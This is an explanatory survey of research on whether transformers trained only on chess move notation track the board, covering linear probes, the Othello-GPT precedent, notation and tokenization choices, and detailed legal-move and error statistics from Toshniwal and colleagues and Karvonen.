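# Linear probes for piece positions and move legality in language models trained on chess notation

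## Chess as text, and what a linear probe reads

A chess language model is a neural network that learns to continue written chess games. Its training data contain only moves, with no diagram of the board, list of pieces or statement of the rules. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposed chess as a test case because a program can compute the exact position after any sequence of moves, while the situation described by ordinary prose is hard to specify. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers from an intermediate stage of the network's computation to predict the piece on each square. If the predictions are accurate, the network has computed a good deal about the board from the moves alone.

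### One opening in two notations

Here is a short opening, four moves by White and three by Black, in the two notations that researchers use most.

| Notation | The same seven moves |
|---|---|
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 |
| PGN | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 4.Bb5 |

UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface protocol for chess programs, writes a move as its starting square followed by its ending square. PGN (Portable Game Notation), the usual format for stored games, gives the piece's initial and its destination, with no initial for a pawn. The UCI move f1b5 doesn't name the piece, so a reader has to remember that a bishop stood on f1. In PGN the same move is Bb5, which names the piece but not its starting square. The reader has to work out that the bishop came from f1, because White's other bishop, on c1, can't reach b5.

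Both lines determine the position completely without stating it. White's queen is on d1 because it hasn't moved from its starting square, but the text never gives the starting position. If Black now plays e5d4, the move captures a white pawn, but UCI doesn't mark captures. If White later castles with e1g1, the rook also moves from h1 to f1, although the text names only the king's squares. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from ten million games, uses chess to test state tracking because the moves determine a hidden board that a program can check square by square. A third notation, FEN, describes the board directly. For the position above, it begins with r1bqkbnr, which is Black's back row, with the 1 marking the empty square where the knight used to be. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trains chess models on both PGN and FEN, and also treats PGN as a sequence of moves and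 FEN as a spatial description. The models relevant here are given only the moves.

### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Toshniwal and colleagues made each square name one token, so f1b5 becomes f1 followed by b5. Their vocabulary has 77 entries: 64 squares, ten piece letters and three special symbols. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, fed the model PGN one character at a time, using a vocabulary of 32 characters. The opening above is 14 tokens under the first scheme and 31 under the second.

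At every point in a game the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at place $t$. The formula contains no term for the board and none for the rules. An illegal continuation costs the model something only because it takes probability away from the move that the player made.

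The networks in question are transformers, which process a sequence in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in Karvonen's chess models. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. Its attention heads copy in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time, computes something further from the result:

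$$x^{l}_{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}^{l}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l}_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{l}_{\text{mid}}).$$

The running vector $x^l$ is the residual stream. There is one per token, every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Anything the model computes about the position has to pass through these vectors, so researchers look there for a representation of the board. The choice of token also matters. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses only the vector at the token that completes a move, such as e4 in e2e4, because the move has not happened until then.

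### What a linear probe is, and why its success is informative

A linear probe is a classifier, trained on the activations of a frozen model, that outputs weighted sums of them and has no hidden layer. (Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights, which training has fixed.) In Karvonen's version there are thirteen possible labels for a square: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The probe for square $i$ is

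$$P_i = \text{softmax}(x\,W_i),$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector and $W_i$ is a table of 512 by 13 weights. Each column of the table yields one weighted sum, the score for one label. The softmax turns the thirteen scores into probabilities without changing their order, and the highest wins. Training changes $W_i$ and nothing else. The correct labels come from a program that replays the games, and the test uses games that the probe was not trained on.

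A linear probe's success is evidence about the model because a linear classifier could not recover the board from the raw text. The moves determine the board, so a strong enough classifier could replay the game, but the piece on a square is not a linear function of the move tokens. Suppose two games of equal length are written in UCI. In game 1 White's queen is on b3 and the bishop is on e2, and in game 2 they are swapped. White can now play b3c4 or e2c4 in either game. The move b3c4 puts a queen on c4 in game 1 but a bishop in game 2, and e2c4 does the reverse. A linear function adds a fixed contribution for each token at each position, so it cannot make the effect of the last move depend on the earlier ones.

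A linear reader of the text gives each token a fixed weight for its place in the game and adds up the weights. Here a positive total means bishop and a negative total means queen. The earlier moves contribute $u_1$ in game 1 and $u_2$ in game 2, and the last move contributes $v_b$ if it starts from b3 and $v_e$ if it starts from e2. The bishop arrives from e2 in game 1 and from b3 in game 2, so $u_1+v_e$ and $u_2+v_b$ must both be positive. The queen arrives in the other two cases, so $u_1+v_b$ and $u_2+v_e$ must both be negative. But each pair adds up to $u_1+u_2+v_b+v_e$, which cannot be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights gives the right piece in all four cases.

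A weighted sum can give the right answer for such squares only if the last move has already been combined with the earlier ones, so when a linear probe on the activations gets them right, the model's layers must have done the combining. PGN avoids this particular example because it names the piece, but the same difficulty arises for the square the piece left. For example, Nd2 empties b1 in one game and f3 in another.

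A probe with a hidden layer gives weaker evidence that the model computed the board state, since the probe can do some of the computation itself. Karvonen (2024) preferred linear probes for this reason in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, arguing that they have so little capacity that their output reflects what the model computed. Linear probes still need a baseline from an untrained copy of the model, because parts of a board can be guessed from simple counts of the moves, and a network with random weights preserves those counts.

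### The Othello precedent

Researchers applied the method to Othello, a simpler game, before they applied it to chess. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The written record lists only the square of each new disc, so a move can change squares that its entry does not mention.

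Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Memorization does not explain this result, because the error rate on the original test games was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games.

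They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty, on this model and on a second one trained on human championship games. The table gives the lowest error each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Model under the probe | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Human championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

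Linear probes did little better on a trained network than on a randomly initialized one. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error to almost zero for the model trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially non-linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned this conclusion about a year later. It used the same random-game model and changed only the labels, from black and white to mine (the colour of the player to move) and yours (the opponent's colour). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75% with black and white.

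The gap has the same cause as the puzzle of the queen and the bishop. A black disc stays black from one move to the next, but it counts as "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. To identify a disc as black from activations that encode "mine" and "yours", a probe must combine the disc's owner with the side to move, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer in all four cases. Karvonen reports Nanda's guess that the hidden layer in the earlier probes had learned to make this combination. That explanation seems likely, and it means that a linear probe can give a negative result because the researcher chose labels that the model does not use.

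Later work has mostly confirmed the Othello finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models with different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) again got 99% accuracy from linear probes, but questioned whether 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares, best describe the network's representation of the board. Its alternative probe learns one set of vectors for squares and another for colours, with a rule for binding the two together. This probe matched the linear probes' accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and the linear probes could be recovered from it. On this account, the linear directions are real but may be projections of a more orderly structure.

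All the near-perfect scores for Othello-GPT came from the model trained on random games. The model trained on human games did much worse, with 9.4% error for the best probe and 5.17% illegal top predictions, and Nanda and colleagues did not study it. The two models differed in both the amount and the kind of training data. The human games came from two collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games (later accounts tend to quote only the larger figure), and a fifth of the total was set aside for validation, which left far less data than the random-game model had. When players choose uniformly among the legal moves, the best possible prediction is the list of legal moves, and a model cannot produce that list reliably without representing something like the board. Human players have habits, and a model can lower its loss considerably by learning them.

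The Othello work left open whether real games suffice as training data. The answer matters beyond board games because, as Karvonen pointed out, nobody can produce computer code by sampling uniformly from all possible programs. Karvonen suspected that the problem was simply a shortage of data and turned to chess, where 16 million human games were available to download. Linear probes were able to read the board from the chess model.

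### Reading the board, scoring the reading, and use

Papers on this topic tend to conflate three questions: whether a probe can read the board from the model's activations at all, how accurately it does so, and whether the model uses that board when it picks a move.

For Othello, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. But even a probe that gets 99.6% of squares right mislabels about one square in every four boards, and a single wrong square can determine whether a move is legal. The baseline is also high, since a linear probe with black and white labels got about 73% of squares right on an untrained Othello network.

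Researchers usually test legality by checking the model's own moves with a program that knows the rules, rather than by training a probe to label moves as legal or illegal. Li and colleagues checked the most probable move. Karvonen sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, which is a stricter test. A model that puts 2% of its probability on illegal moves can pass the first check every time but will fail the second about once in fifty tries. Toshniwal and colleagues gave the model the moves of a game so far and the starting square of the next move. In the opening above, after Black's h7h6 and the token f1, the legal ending squares are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6.

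A legal move is weak evidence that the model represents the board, because the model may predict a move like Bb5 just because it is common in similar openings. An accurate probe shows that the board information is present, but the model might choose its moves by some other means. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers edit the activations during a run, leave the input moves unchanged, and check whether the predictions follow the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did this in an Othello model, adding a probe direction to the residual stream to change the colour of one disc. The average number of wrong predictions, measured against the legal moves of the altered board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

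In the same paper, from about the thirtieth move onward, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the fully correct board did, so the model could hardly have derived those moves from the complete board. Edits still worked in these late positions, averaging 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network contains several circuits for finding legal moves, and that a simpler one often finds them first late in the game, when few squares are left to fill.

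## Choosing the notation, the games and the model

Much of the research on how chess language models track the board relies on three training recipes. One comes from Toshniwal and colleagues and another from Karvonen. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) uses the third, which comes from a 2024 conference paper. All three recipes use the design of OpenAI's early GPT models but train the networks from scratch, without OpenAI's learned weights.

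| | Toshniwal and colleagues | Karvonen | Davis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | UCI | PGN | UCI |
| Usual token | a square | a character | a square |
| Vocabulary | 77 | 32 | 72 |
| Layers | 12 | 8 or 16 | 12 |
| Residual-stream width | 768 | 512 | 768 |
| Parameters | 85 million | 25 or 50 million | about 85 million |
| Training games | 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 | 16 million | 94 million |
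| Source of games | Millionbase, a collection of high-quality games | Lichess, a chess website | Lichess, June 2023 |
| Passes through the games | up to 10 | about 9 | 1 |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 1,023 characters | 512 tokens |
| Legal moves | 97.7% (ending squares only) | 99.6% or 99.8% | 99.9% |

These models take little compute to train. Training on the largest of Toshniwal's datasets took less than a day on one consumer graphics card. Karvonen's 8-layer model took 72 hours on one card, and the 16-layer model took 38 hours on four.

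### What each notation makes easy or hard

UCI's main advantage is that researchers can query the model with a starting square, such as f1 in the opening from the previous section. PGN doesn't allow this, because in the same opening the letter B could mean the bishop on f1 or the one on c1. Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI for that reason. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of chess understanding for general language models, uses UCI for a similar reason, since the string alone identifies the move and a program can score it without consulting the board. Researchers can't use plain UCI to ask where the knights are, so Toshniwal and colleagues also trained versions with piece letters inserted before some moves. The six piece letters account for most of the difference between their vocabulary and that of Davis and colleagues, who left them out.

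PGN gives the model more information about the board than UCI does. It names the piece, marks captures with an x, and adds a file or rank when two pieces of the same kind could reach the same square. It also marks check with + and checkmate with #, as *ChessGPT* (2023) explains in its guide to the formats. A UCI model has to infer all of this. A PGN model is also trained to predict these marks, and it can't reliably predict a + without working out whether the move attacks the king. Legal-move rates for PGN and UCI models are therefore not directly comparable, and the models also trained on different games.

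Karvonen used single characters partly to keep the model small. The 32 symbols are ten digits, eight file letters, five piece letters and nine other signs. An ordinary language-model tokenizer has 50,257 entries, and each would need its own vector of 512 numbers. This would add about 25 million parameters, as many as the whole 8-layer model has.

With one token per character, most tokens fall in the middle of a move, where the position is undefined. After "4.B", White has chosen to move a bishop but hasn't moved it yet. "Nb" could continue as "Nb5", where b is part of the destination, or as "Nbd2", where b identifies the knight that is moving. Karvonen avoided the problem by reading activations only at the full stop before White's move and at the space before Black's. UCI with one token per square has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the position is undefined only after the starting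 square and, when a pawn promotes, before the promotion letter.

With a vocabulary of whole moves, every token in a game corresponds to exactly one position. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, gave each of the 1,968 possible UCI moves its own token, and *Chess-World-Model* has 20,482 tokens, many of which never occur in a legal game. But a researcher can no longer prompt with a starting square alone, and nothing initially indicates to the model that two tokens involve the same piece or the same square. *CHSM8* (2026) raises this last objection and splits each move into separate fields, such as starting square, destination and promotion.

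The preference for UCI doesn't extend to general language models whose training already included some chess from the web. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained such models to play and found that they learned with PGN-style moves but did much worse with UCI, plausibly because UCI is rarer in their earlier training text. A network trained from scratch has no earlier exposure to either notation.

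### How much data, and how large a network

Toshniwal and colleagues varied the amount of training data while keeping the network fixed. When the model was given a move's starting square, its top choice of ending square was legal 74.0% of the time with 15,000 games, 92.9% with 50,000 and 97.7% with 200,000.

The mix of errors also changed with more training games. In 1,000 test positions, the model trained on the fewest games made 168 moves that were impossible for that type of piece, such as moving a bishop like a knight, while the model trained on the most games made one. Moves through an occupied square fell less sharply, from 48 to 10, as did moves that left the player's own king in check, from 40 to 12. A model can avoid the first kind of error by tracking which piece is on the starting square, but avoiding the other two requires the positions of several pieces.

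A larger network doesn't make up for missing data. When Toshniwal and colleagues doubled the depth to 24 layers and widened the network, accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 67.8% on the smallest training set and rose slightly, to 98.2%, on the largest. Karvonen used far more games and got a clearer benefit from depth. Going from 8 to 16 layers cut the rate of illegal moves from 0.4% to 0.2%.

The network also needs access to the whole game. A rook that hasn't moved since the start may matter on move 60, and the only evidence for its position is that no earlier move touched it. Limiting attention to the last 50 tokens, about 25 moves, lowered the score of Toshniwal's 12-layer model from 97.7% to 95.8% with 200,000 training games, and from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000. An LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses the past into a fixed-size memory, reached 93.4% on the largest set. That result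 may not apply to all networks with a fixed-size memory. In *Chess-World-Model*, newer designs of this kind clearly outperformed a transformer at about 3 and 8 million parameters, though they learned from labelled boards and did not have to predict moves.

### Legal-move rates and where they break down

Karvonen's two trained networks produced legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. The untrained versions produced none, so the legal moves were entirely due to training. A third model, with 16 layers, was trained on games in which Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, played White against versions of itself at various strengths. It produced legal moves 99.7% of the time.

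Davis and colleagues list their 99.9% beside 97.7% for Toshniwal's model and call the result a slight improvement, but the two numbers measure different things. Toshniwal's model was given the starting square, which makes the task easier, but all its test positions came 51 to 100 moves into a game and none involved a pawn move, which probably makes it harder. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* offers a fairer comparison, because its 24 models include ordinary next-token models with Toshniwal's tokens and nearly the same network. One such model trained on 500,000 Millionbase games played legal moves 96.4% of the time, and one trained on 16 million Lichess games did so 99.85% of the time. Most of the gap therefore comes from the number of games, and little of it from the recipe.

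Even at rates this high, a model still makes illegal moves in a fair number of games. The Lichess games in that collection average about 70 single moves, or 35 for each side. If errors were independent, a model that is right 99.6% of the time would make at least one illegal move in about 13% of games in which it played 35 moves. That share would fall to 7% at 99.8% accuracy and 3% at 99.9%. Errors are not independent, however, because they cluster in certain kinds of position.

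Promotions are one such cluster. Davis and colleagues found that most of their model's illegal moves came immediately after a pawn had promoted. They blame rarity, because only a third of games contain a promotion and promotion letters make up about one token in a thousand, which creates something like the problem of rare words in ordinary text. Rarity may be part of the explanation, but a third of 94 million games still gives the model more than 30 million games with a promotion to learn from. It could also matter that a new queen attacks many squares and often gives check, so misreading that one piece as a pawn would make many illegal replies look legal.

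Karvonen's limit of 1,023 characters also restricts game length, to about 92 turns, or 184 single moves. For longer games, the user has to cut off the beginning, and the remaining text no longer determines the board, though the model can still produce legal moves from it. In the first version of the results, Karvonen's code mistakenly counted every game still running at the cutoff as a draw. A recount based on Stockfish's evaluation of the final positions gave Stockfish the win in 77% of those games.

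Token limits are less restrictive in UCI, where 512 tokens hold roughly 250 moves, but a model can fail well before its input is full. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained its models only on games of up to 150 moves, and many of them became extremely unreliable soon after that length. A model that computed the next board purely from the current one should not become less reliable just because a game is longer.

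### The check for memorised games

A model trained on millions of games might just be repeating games from its training data. Karvonen had the full training set and tested this by searching it for a random sample of 100 games that the model had played. By the time each side had made ten moves, none of the 100 matched a training game.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model makes legal moves by copying whole games. With zero matches in 100 games, the true share of copied games could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far too low to produce a legal-move rate above 99%. The check does not rule out copying at a smaller scale. Most moves in a new game can still be stock replies to familiar arrangements of a few pieces, and a model could have learned those replies without tracking all 64 squares.

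Toshniwal's tests offer some evidence that such habits matter. None of the test prefixes appeared in the training data, so the model could not recite there either. When the prompt named the piece that the player actually moved, the model gave a legal ending square 97.7% of the time. When it named another piece that could legally move, the rate fell to 91.9%. The rules are the same in both cases, but in the second the model often had to complete a move that no sensible player would make.

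### What human games and random games teach

Human games contain almost no illegal moves, such as moving a rook diagonally, and few terrible ones, such as hanging a queen. A model trained on them can predict well by giving both kinds of move almost no probability, without distinguishing between them. Random games remove this ambiguity because players who choose uniformly among legal moves eventually make every kind of bad move but never an illegal one.

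Toshniwal and colleagues saw this effect when they tested how well a model predicts all the legal ending squares for a given piece. If the piece had five, they measured what share of the model's top five choices were legal. Their 12-layer model, trained on 200,000 games in plain UCI, scored 85.6%, while its top choice alone was legal 97.7% of the time. They attribute the difference to training on real games, where players make "meaningful" moves and ignore many of the legal ones.

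Ordinary legal-move rates barely show the difference between training on random games and training on human games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, next-token models trained on 500,000 random games and on 500,000 human games scored 96.3% and 96.4% on unseen games of their own kind. With 10 million random games and 16 million human ones, the scores were 99.86% and 99.85%. The human-trained model has an easier task, though, because it only needs to find one plausible move that is legal. In random play, many legal moves are equally likely, so a model that slightly overestimates the probability of an illegal move can rank it first.

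The difference appears when models trained on human games face unfamiliar positions. In the same paper, the Lichess model played against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and a game counted as a failure if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The model failed in 10.7% of games that opened with ten moves from its training data and in 49.5% of games that opened with 60 random moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) says more generally that such models infer legality from statistical patterns in game records, which leaves them prone to illegal moves when the character of the positions changes.

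A network trained on human games can be less accurate on random games even when its training labels give the correct board for every position. The largest networks in *Chess-World-Model*, which were trained this way, recovered the complete state of the game in at least 99.95% of positions from human games, but in only 96.60% to 99.03% of positions from random games of the same lengths, depending on the design.

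Training on more human games helps, and may help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained a model of 355 million parameters, starting from GPT-2's weights, on 91 million human games. Its top move was legal in 99.9% of positions from random games, which suggests that a model can learn most of the rules from that many human games well enough to apply them to a different style of play. But when the side to move was in check, the rate fell to 96.6% in random games, while it stayed at 100.0% in human games. Check forbids most of the moves that would otherwise be legal, and a model seems to need examples of replies to check to learn this. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a 64-million-parameter model without ever training it to predict a reply to check. In such positions, it put 48% of its probability on moves that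 ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model trained on the replies.

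## Asking the model by prompt where its pieces are

Toshniwal and colleagues prompted their models with the prefix of a game and one starting square. They took the next token as the model's prediction of where the piece on that square would move. The method needs no trained probe, so a correct answer can't come partly from a second network's computation. But it can test only what the notation can express, and it checks the model's output, not its intermediate computation.

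### Four questions about one position

The opening used earlier, stopped before White's fourth move, gives the prefix e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6. In the game, White continued with f1b5. If the prompt is f1, any of the bishop's five legal destinations is correct. A wrong answer of g1 would suggest that the model has failed to track which piece is on f1, because bishops don't move sideways. An answer of g2 would suggest that it has failed to track the white pawn there.

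The prompt can also be a piece letter. After N, the model should name the square of a white knight that can move, either f3 or b1. Answering c6 would be wrong because the knight there is Black's and it is White's turn.

Toshniwal and colleagues asked each kind of question in two versions, one about the piece the player moved next ("actual") and one about another piece that could legally have moved ("other").

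| Task | Prompt | Square in the move played | All legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | f1 | b5 | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
| End-Other | f3 | none | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
| Start-Actual | B | f1 | f1, c1 |
| Start-Other | N | none | f3, b1 |

The starting-square tasks also test the model's knowledge of the rules a little, since a piece counts only if it has a legal move. After R, the only right answer is h1, because White's own knight and pawn block the rook on a1. These prompts can't test what the model knows about pieces with no legal move, the opponent's pieces or empty squares.

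There are three ways to score an answer. Exact-move accuracy counts only the square from the game, so for f1 it accepts b5 and nothing else. It applies only to the two "actual" tasks, because for the other pieces no move was played. Legal-move accuracy accepts any legal answer but looks only at the model's most probable token. R-precision looks further down the list. If a prompt has $R$ legal answers, then

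$$\text{R-precision} = \frac{\text{number of legal answers among the model's top } R \text{ tokens}}{R}.$$

Suppose the model's five most probable tokens after f1 are b5, c4, e2, d3 and g2. The top choice, b5, is legal and matches the game, so both accuracies count it as correct. R-precision is four out of five, or 80%, because the top five include the illegal g2 instead of the legal a6.

The 1,000 test prefixes came from 50,000 games that Toshniwal and colleagues had set aside. The prompts leave out pawns because pawns have so few possible moves. Each prefix contains 51 to 100 single moves, or 100 to 200 tokens, and by then few pieces are still where they started. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error is about one percentage point either way for a score near 97% and nearly three for a score near 74%, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

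### Putting piece letters into the training text

The prompt N works only with models trained on text with some piece letters added, a method Toshniwal and colleagues call randomly annotated piece types, or RAP. Before each move in a training game, the letter of the moving piece appears with a fixed probability $p$. With $p$ at 15%, the first three moves of the opening might be written e2 e4 P e7 e5 g1 f3, where P marks Black's pawn move. With $p$ at 100%, they are always written P e2 e4 P e7 e5 N g1 f3.

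The letter comes before the starting square, so the token that follows an N in training is always the square of a knight. A model that doesn't track the knights predicts this token less well and has a higher loss. The letters therefore teach the model to follow a piece letter with a square that holds that piece, and they also give it some direct training in where the pieces are.

At test time, the only piece letter is the prompt at the end. Piece letters in the prefix would make the task much easier, because the model could find a knight by looking for the squares that followed a recent N. Without them, it has to follow a chain of moves. If a game contains g1f3 and later f3e5, the piece on e5 is a knight only because a knight stood on g1 at the start, and no token indicates this. Toshniwal and colleagues measured how much the missing letters matter with a second variant in which every move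 includes its piece letter in both training and testing.

They chose $p$ from 5, 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100% by comparing the models' perplexity on games held out from training. Perplexity here is the exponential of the average loss per move. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely moves. The held-out games contained no letters, and the calculation ignored any probability the model gave to letters.

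The best value of $p$ was 25% for the models trained on 15,000 and 50,000 games, and 15% for the one trained on 200,000. A low $p$ gives the model few letters to learn from, but a high $p$ makes the training text unlike the test games, which have no letters. At 100%, the perplexity was too high to include in the published graph. The smallest training set has 1.1 million moves, so at 25% each pass includes about 275,000 letters. The largest has 15 million moves, so even at 15% each pass includes about 2.25 million. With that many letters, adding more probably taught the model little, while the mismatch with the test games still did harm.

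| Training games | Perplexity, plain UCI | Perplexity with RAP |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 23.6 | 15.9 |
| 50,000 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| 200,000 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

On the smallest training set, RAP lowered perplexity by a third. The held-out games contained no piece letters, so the model must have become better at following the moves themselves. The benefit nearly disappeared at 200,000 training games, presumably because the model can learn most of the same things from that many games without the letters.

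### Finding the pieces

The next table gives the results for the starting-square tasks.

| Training games | Letters in the test prefix | Legal, actual piece | Legal, other piece | Exact move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | no (RAP) | 91.3% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| 15,000 | yes | 99.2% | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | no (RAP) | 98.2% | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| 50,000 | yes | 99.9% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| 200,000 | no (RAP) | 100.0% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
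| 200,000 | yes | 99.9% | 99.7% | 91.1% |

With 200,000 training games, the RAP model named a correct square for all 1,000 prompts about the piece that moved next, and for all but four about another piece. On the smallest training set, including piece letters in the prefix raised accuracy from 91.3% to 99.2%. This difference is roughly how much accuracy the model loses when it has to work out from bare squares which piece made each move. With 200,000 games, there was no difference.

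Picking at random among the legal answers would match the exact move played 86.0% of the time, because most prompts have only one legal answer (about 72% of them, if none has more than two). The RAP model trained on 15,000 games scored lower, at 78.8%. But when its answer was legal, it matched the game 86% of the time (78.8 out of 91.3), the same as random picking. That model could usually locate the pieces but was hardly better than chance at predicting which of two knights a player would move. The model trained on the most games scored 91.8%, a little better than chance.

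The models with these scores were partly trained for the task. Each RAP letter is a partial label, since it gives the type of one piece on one square, and the largest training set contains millions of them. The 100% therefore doesn't show that a model trained on moves alone tracks its pieces equally well. This test can't be run on a plain UCI model, but the ending-square tasks can.

### Naming a legal destination

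The ending-square tasks therefore allow a direct comparison between plain UCI and RAP.

| Training games | Training text | Legal, actual piece | R-precision, actual piece | Legal, other piece | Exact move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | plain UCI | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 26.7% |
| 15,000 | RAP | 88.4% | 75.5% | 80.4% | 33.3% |
| 50,000 | plain UCI | 92.9% | 80.6% | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| 50,000 | RAP | 94.9% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 45.9% |
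| 200,000 | plain UCI | 97.7% | 85.6% | 91.9% | 52.0% |
| 200,000 | RAP | 97.0% | 86.1% | 93.1% | 54.7% |

RAP raised the legal-move score by more than 14 points on the smallest training set. On the largest, the score was slightly lower with RAP than without it, but the difference is within sampling error.

A random choice among the legal destinations would match the one played in the game 19.6% of the time, so a prompt typically has about five legal answers. The plain UCI model trained on 200,000 games matched it 52.0% of the time. The model predicts the destination far better than chance, which it does not do for the choice between two knights. It learned a good deal about how people play as well as which moves are legal.

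### Which illegal moves remain

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted every illegal answer into one of four types. The position after h7h6 has examples of the first three, all starting from f1:

- An unreachable square is one that no kind of piece could reach from the starting square, such as b4.
- A wrong-piece error, which they call a syntax error, is a move that some other kind of piece could make, such as a bishop going from f1 to g1.
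- A blocked path means that the piece can move in that direction but something is in the way. The pawn on g2 stops the bishop from going to g2 or h3.
- An exposed king (in their term, a pseudo-legal error) means that the piece can make the move, but the player's own king would then be in check.

The last type needs a slightly different game. Suppose Black had played d7d6 instead of h7h6, and White had then played f1b5. Only the knight on c6 now shields Black's king from the bishop, so the knight can't legally capture the pawn on d4, even though that is a normal knight move.

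Each model produced fewer than five unreachable squares. The counts for the other types are out of 1,000 prompts about the piece the player moved.

| Training games | Training text | Wrong piece | Blocked path | Exposed king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | plain UCI | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 15,000 | RAP | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 50,000 | plain UCI | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | RAP | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 200,000 | plain UCI | 1 | 10 | 12 |
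| 200,000 | RAP | 0 | 19 | 11 |

On the smallest training set, RAP reduced wrong-piece errors from 168 to 20 and left other errors about the same. The reduction accounts for the whole gain in legality. This is expected, because the letters identify the moving piece but don't show what stands in its way or whether its king is safe.

Blocked-path errors even rose slightly with RAP, from 48 to 58, and reached 99 when every move included its piece letter in both training and testing. Some of the extra errors are probably prompts that would otherwise have produced a wrong-piece error. A model that mistakes a rook for a bishop will often name a diagonal square, which counts as a wrong-piece error whatever is in the way. Once it has the piece right, it can still make a blocked-path error by moving the rook through another piece. The increase therefore needn't mean that the letters made the models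 worse at detecting obstacles.

More data cut wrong-piece errors much faster than the other two types, which depend on the positions of several pieces.

Shubham Toshniwal's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), breaks down the remaining errors of the plain UCI model trained on 200,000 games. For errors that expose the king, it separates the prompts by whether the king was already in check and whether the prompt named the king.

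| Situation | Errors, actual piece | Errors, other piece |
|---|---|---|
| In check, the king moves | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| In check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, the king moves | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

The overall figure of 97.7% combines very uneven results. The model made no such error in 1,454 prompts where the king was not in check and some other piece moved. When the king was in check and another piece had to block the check or capture the attacker, the model failed on 7 of 26 prompts about the actual piece and on almost half of those about another piece. The samples with the king in check are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

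The zeros in the last row are weak evidence that the model avoids exposing its king, because most prompts in that row gave it little opportunity to do so. Each prompt names a piece with at least one legal move. A knight that shields its king from attack has no legal moves, so the prompts never name one. A rook, bishop or queen in the same situation can sometimes move along the line of attack, but this doesn't happen often.

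Blocked-path errors were also more common on prompts about a rook that the player left alone (17 of 267) than on prompts about a rook that the player moved (3 of 355). These illegal moves were longer on average than the legal ones, which makes sense because a longer move crosses more squares that the model has to track as empty.

Toshniwal offers several possible reasons why prompts about other pieces are harder. One is that a larger share of them are about kings, and king moves carry a higher risk of exposing the king. Kings make up about a third of these prompts, compared with 13% of prompts about the piece the player actually moved. This is only part of the explanation, because the table above shows a gap even among king moves. When the king was not in check, the error rate was 4% for kings that the player moved and over 10% for kings that the player left alone.

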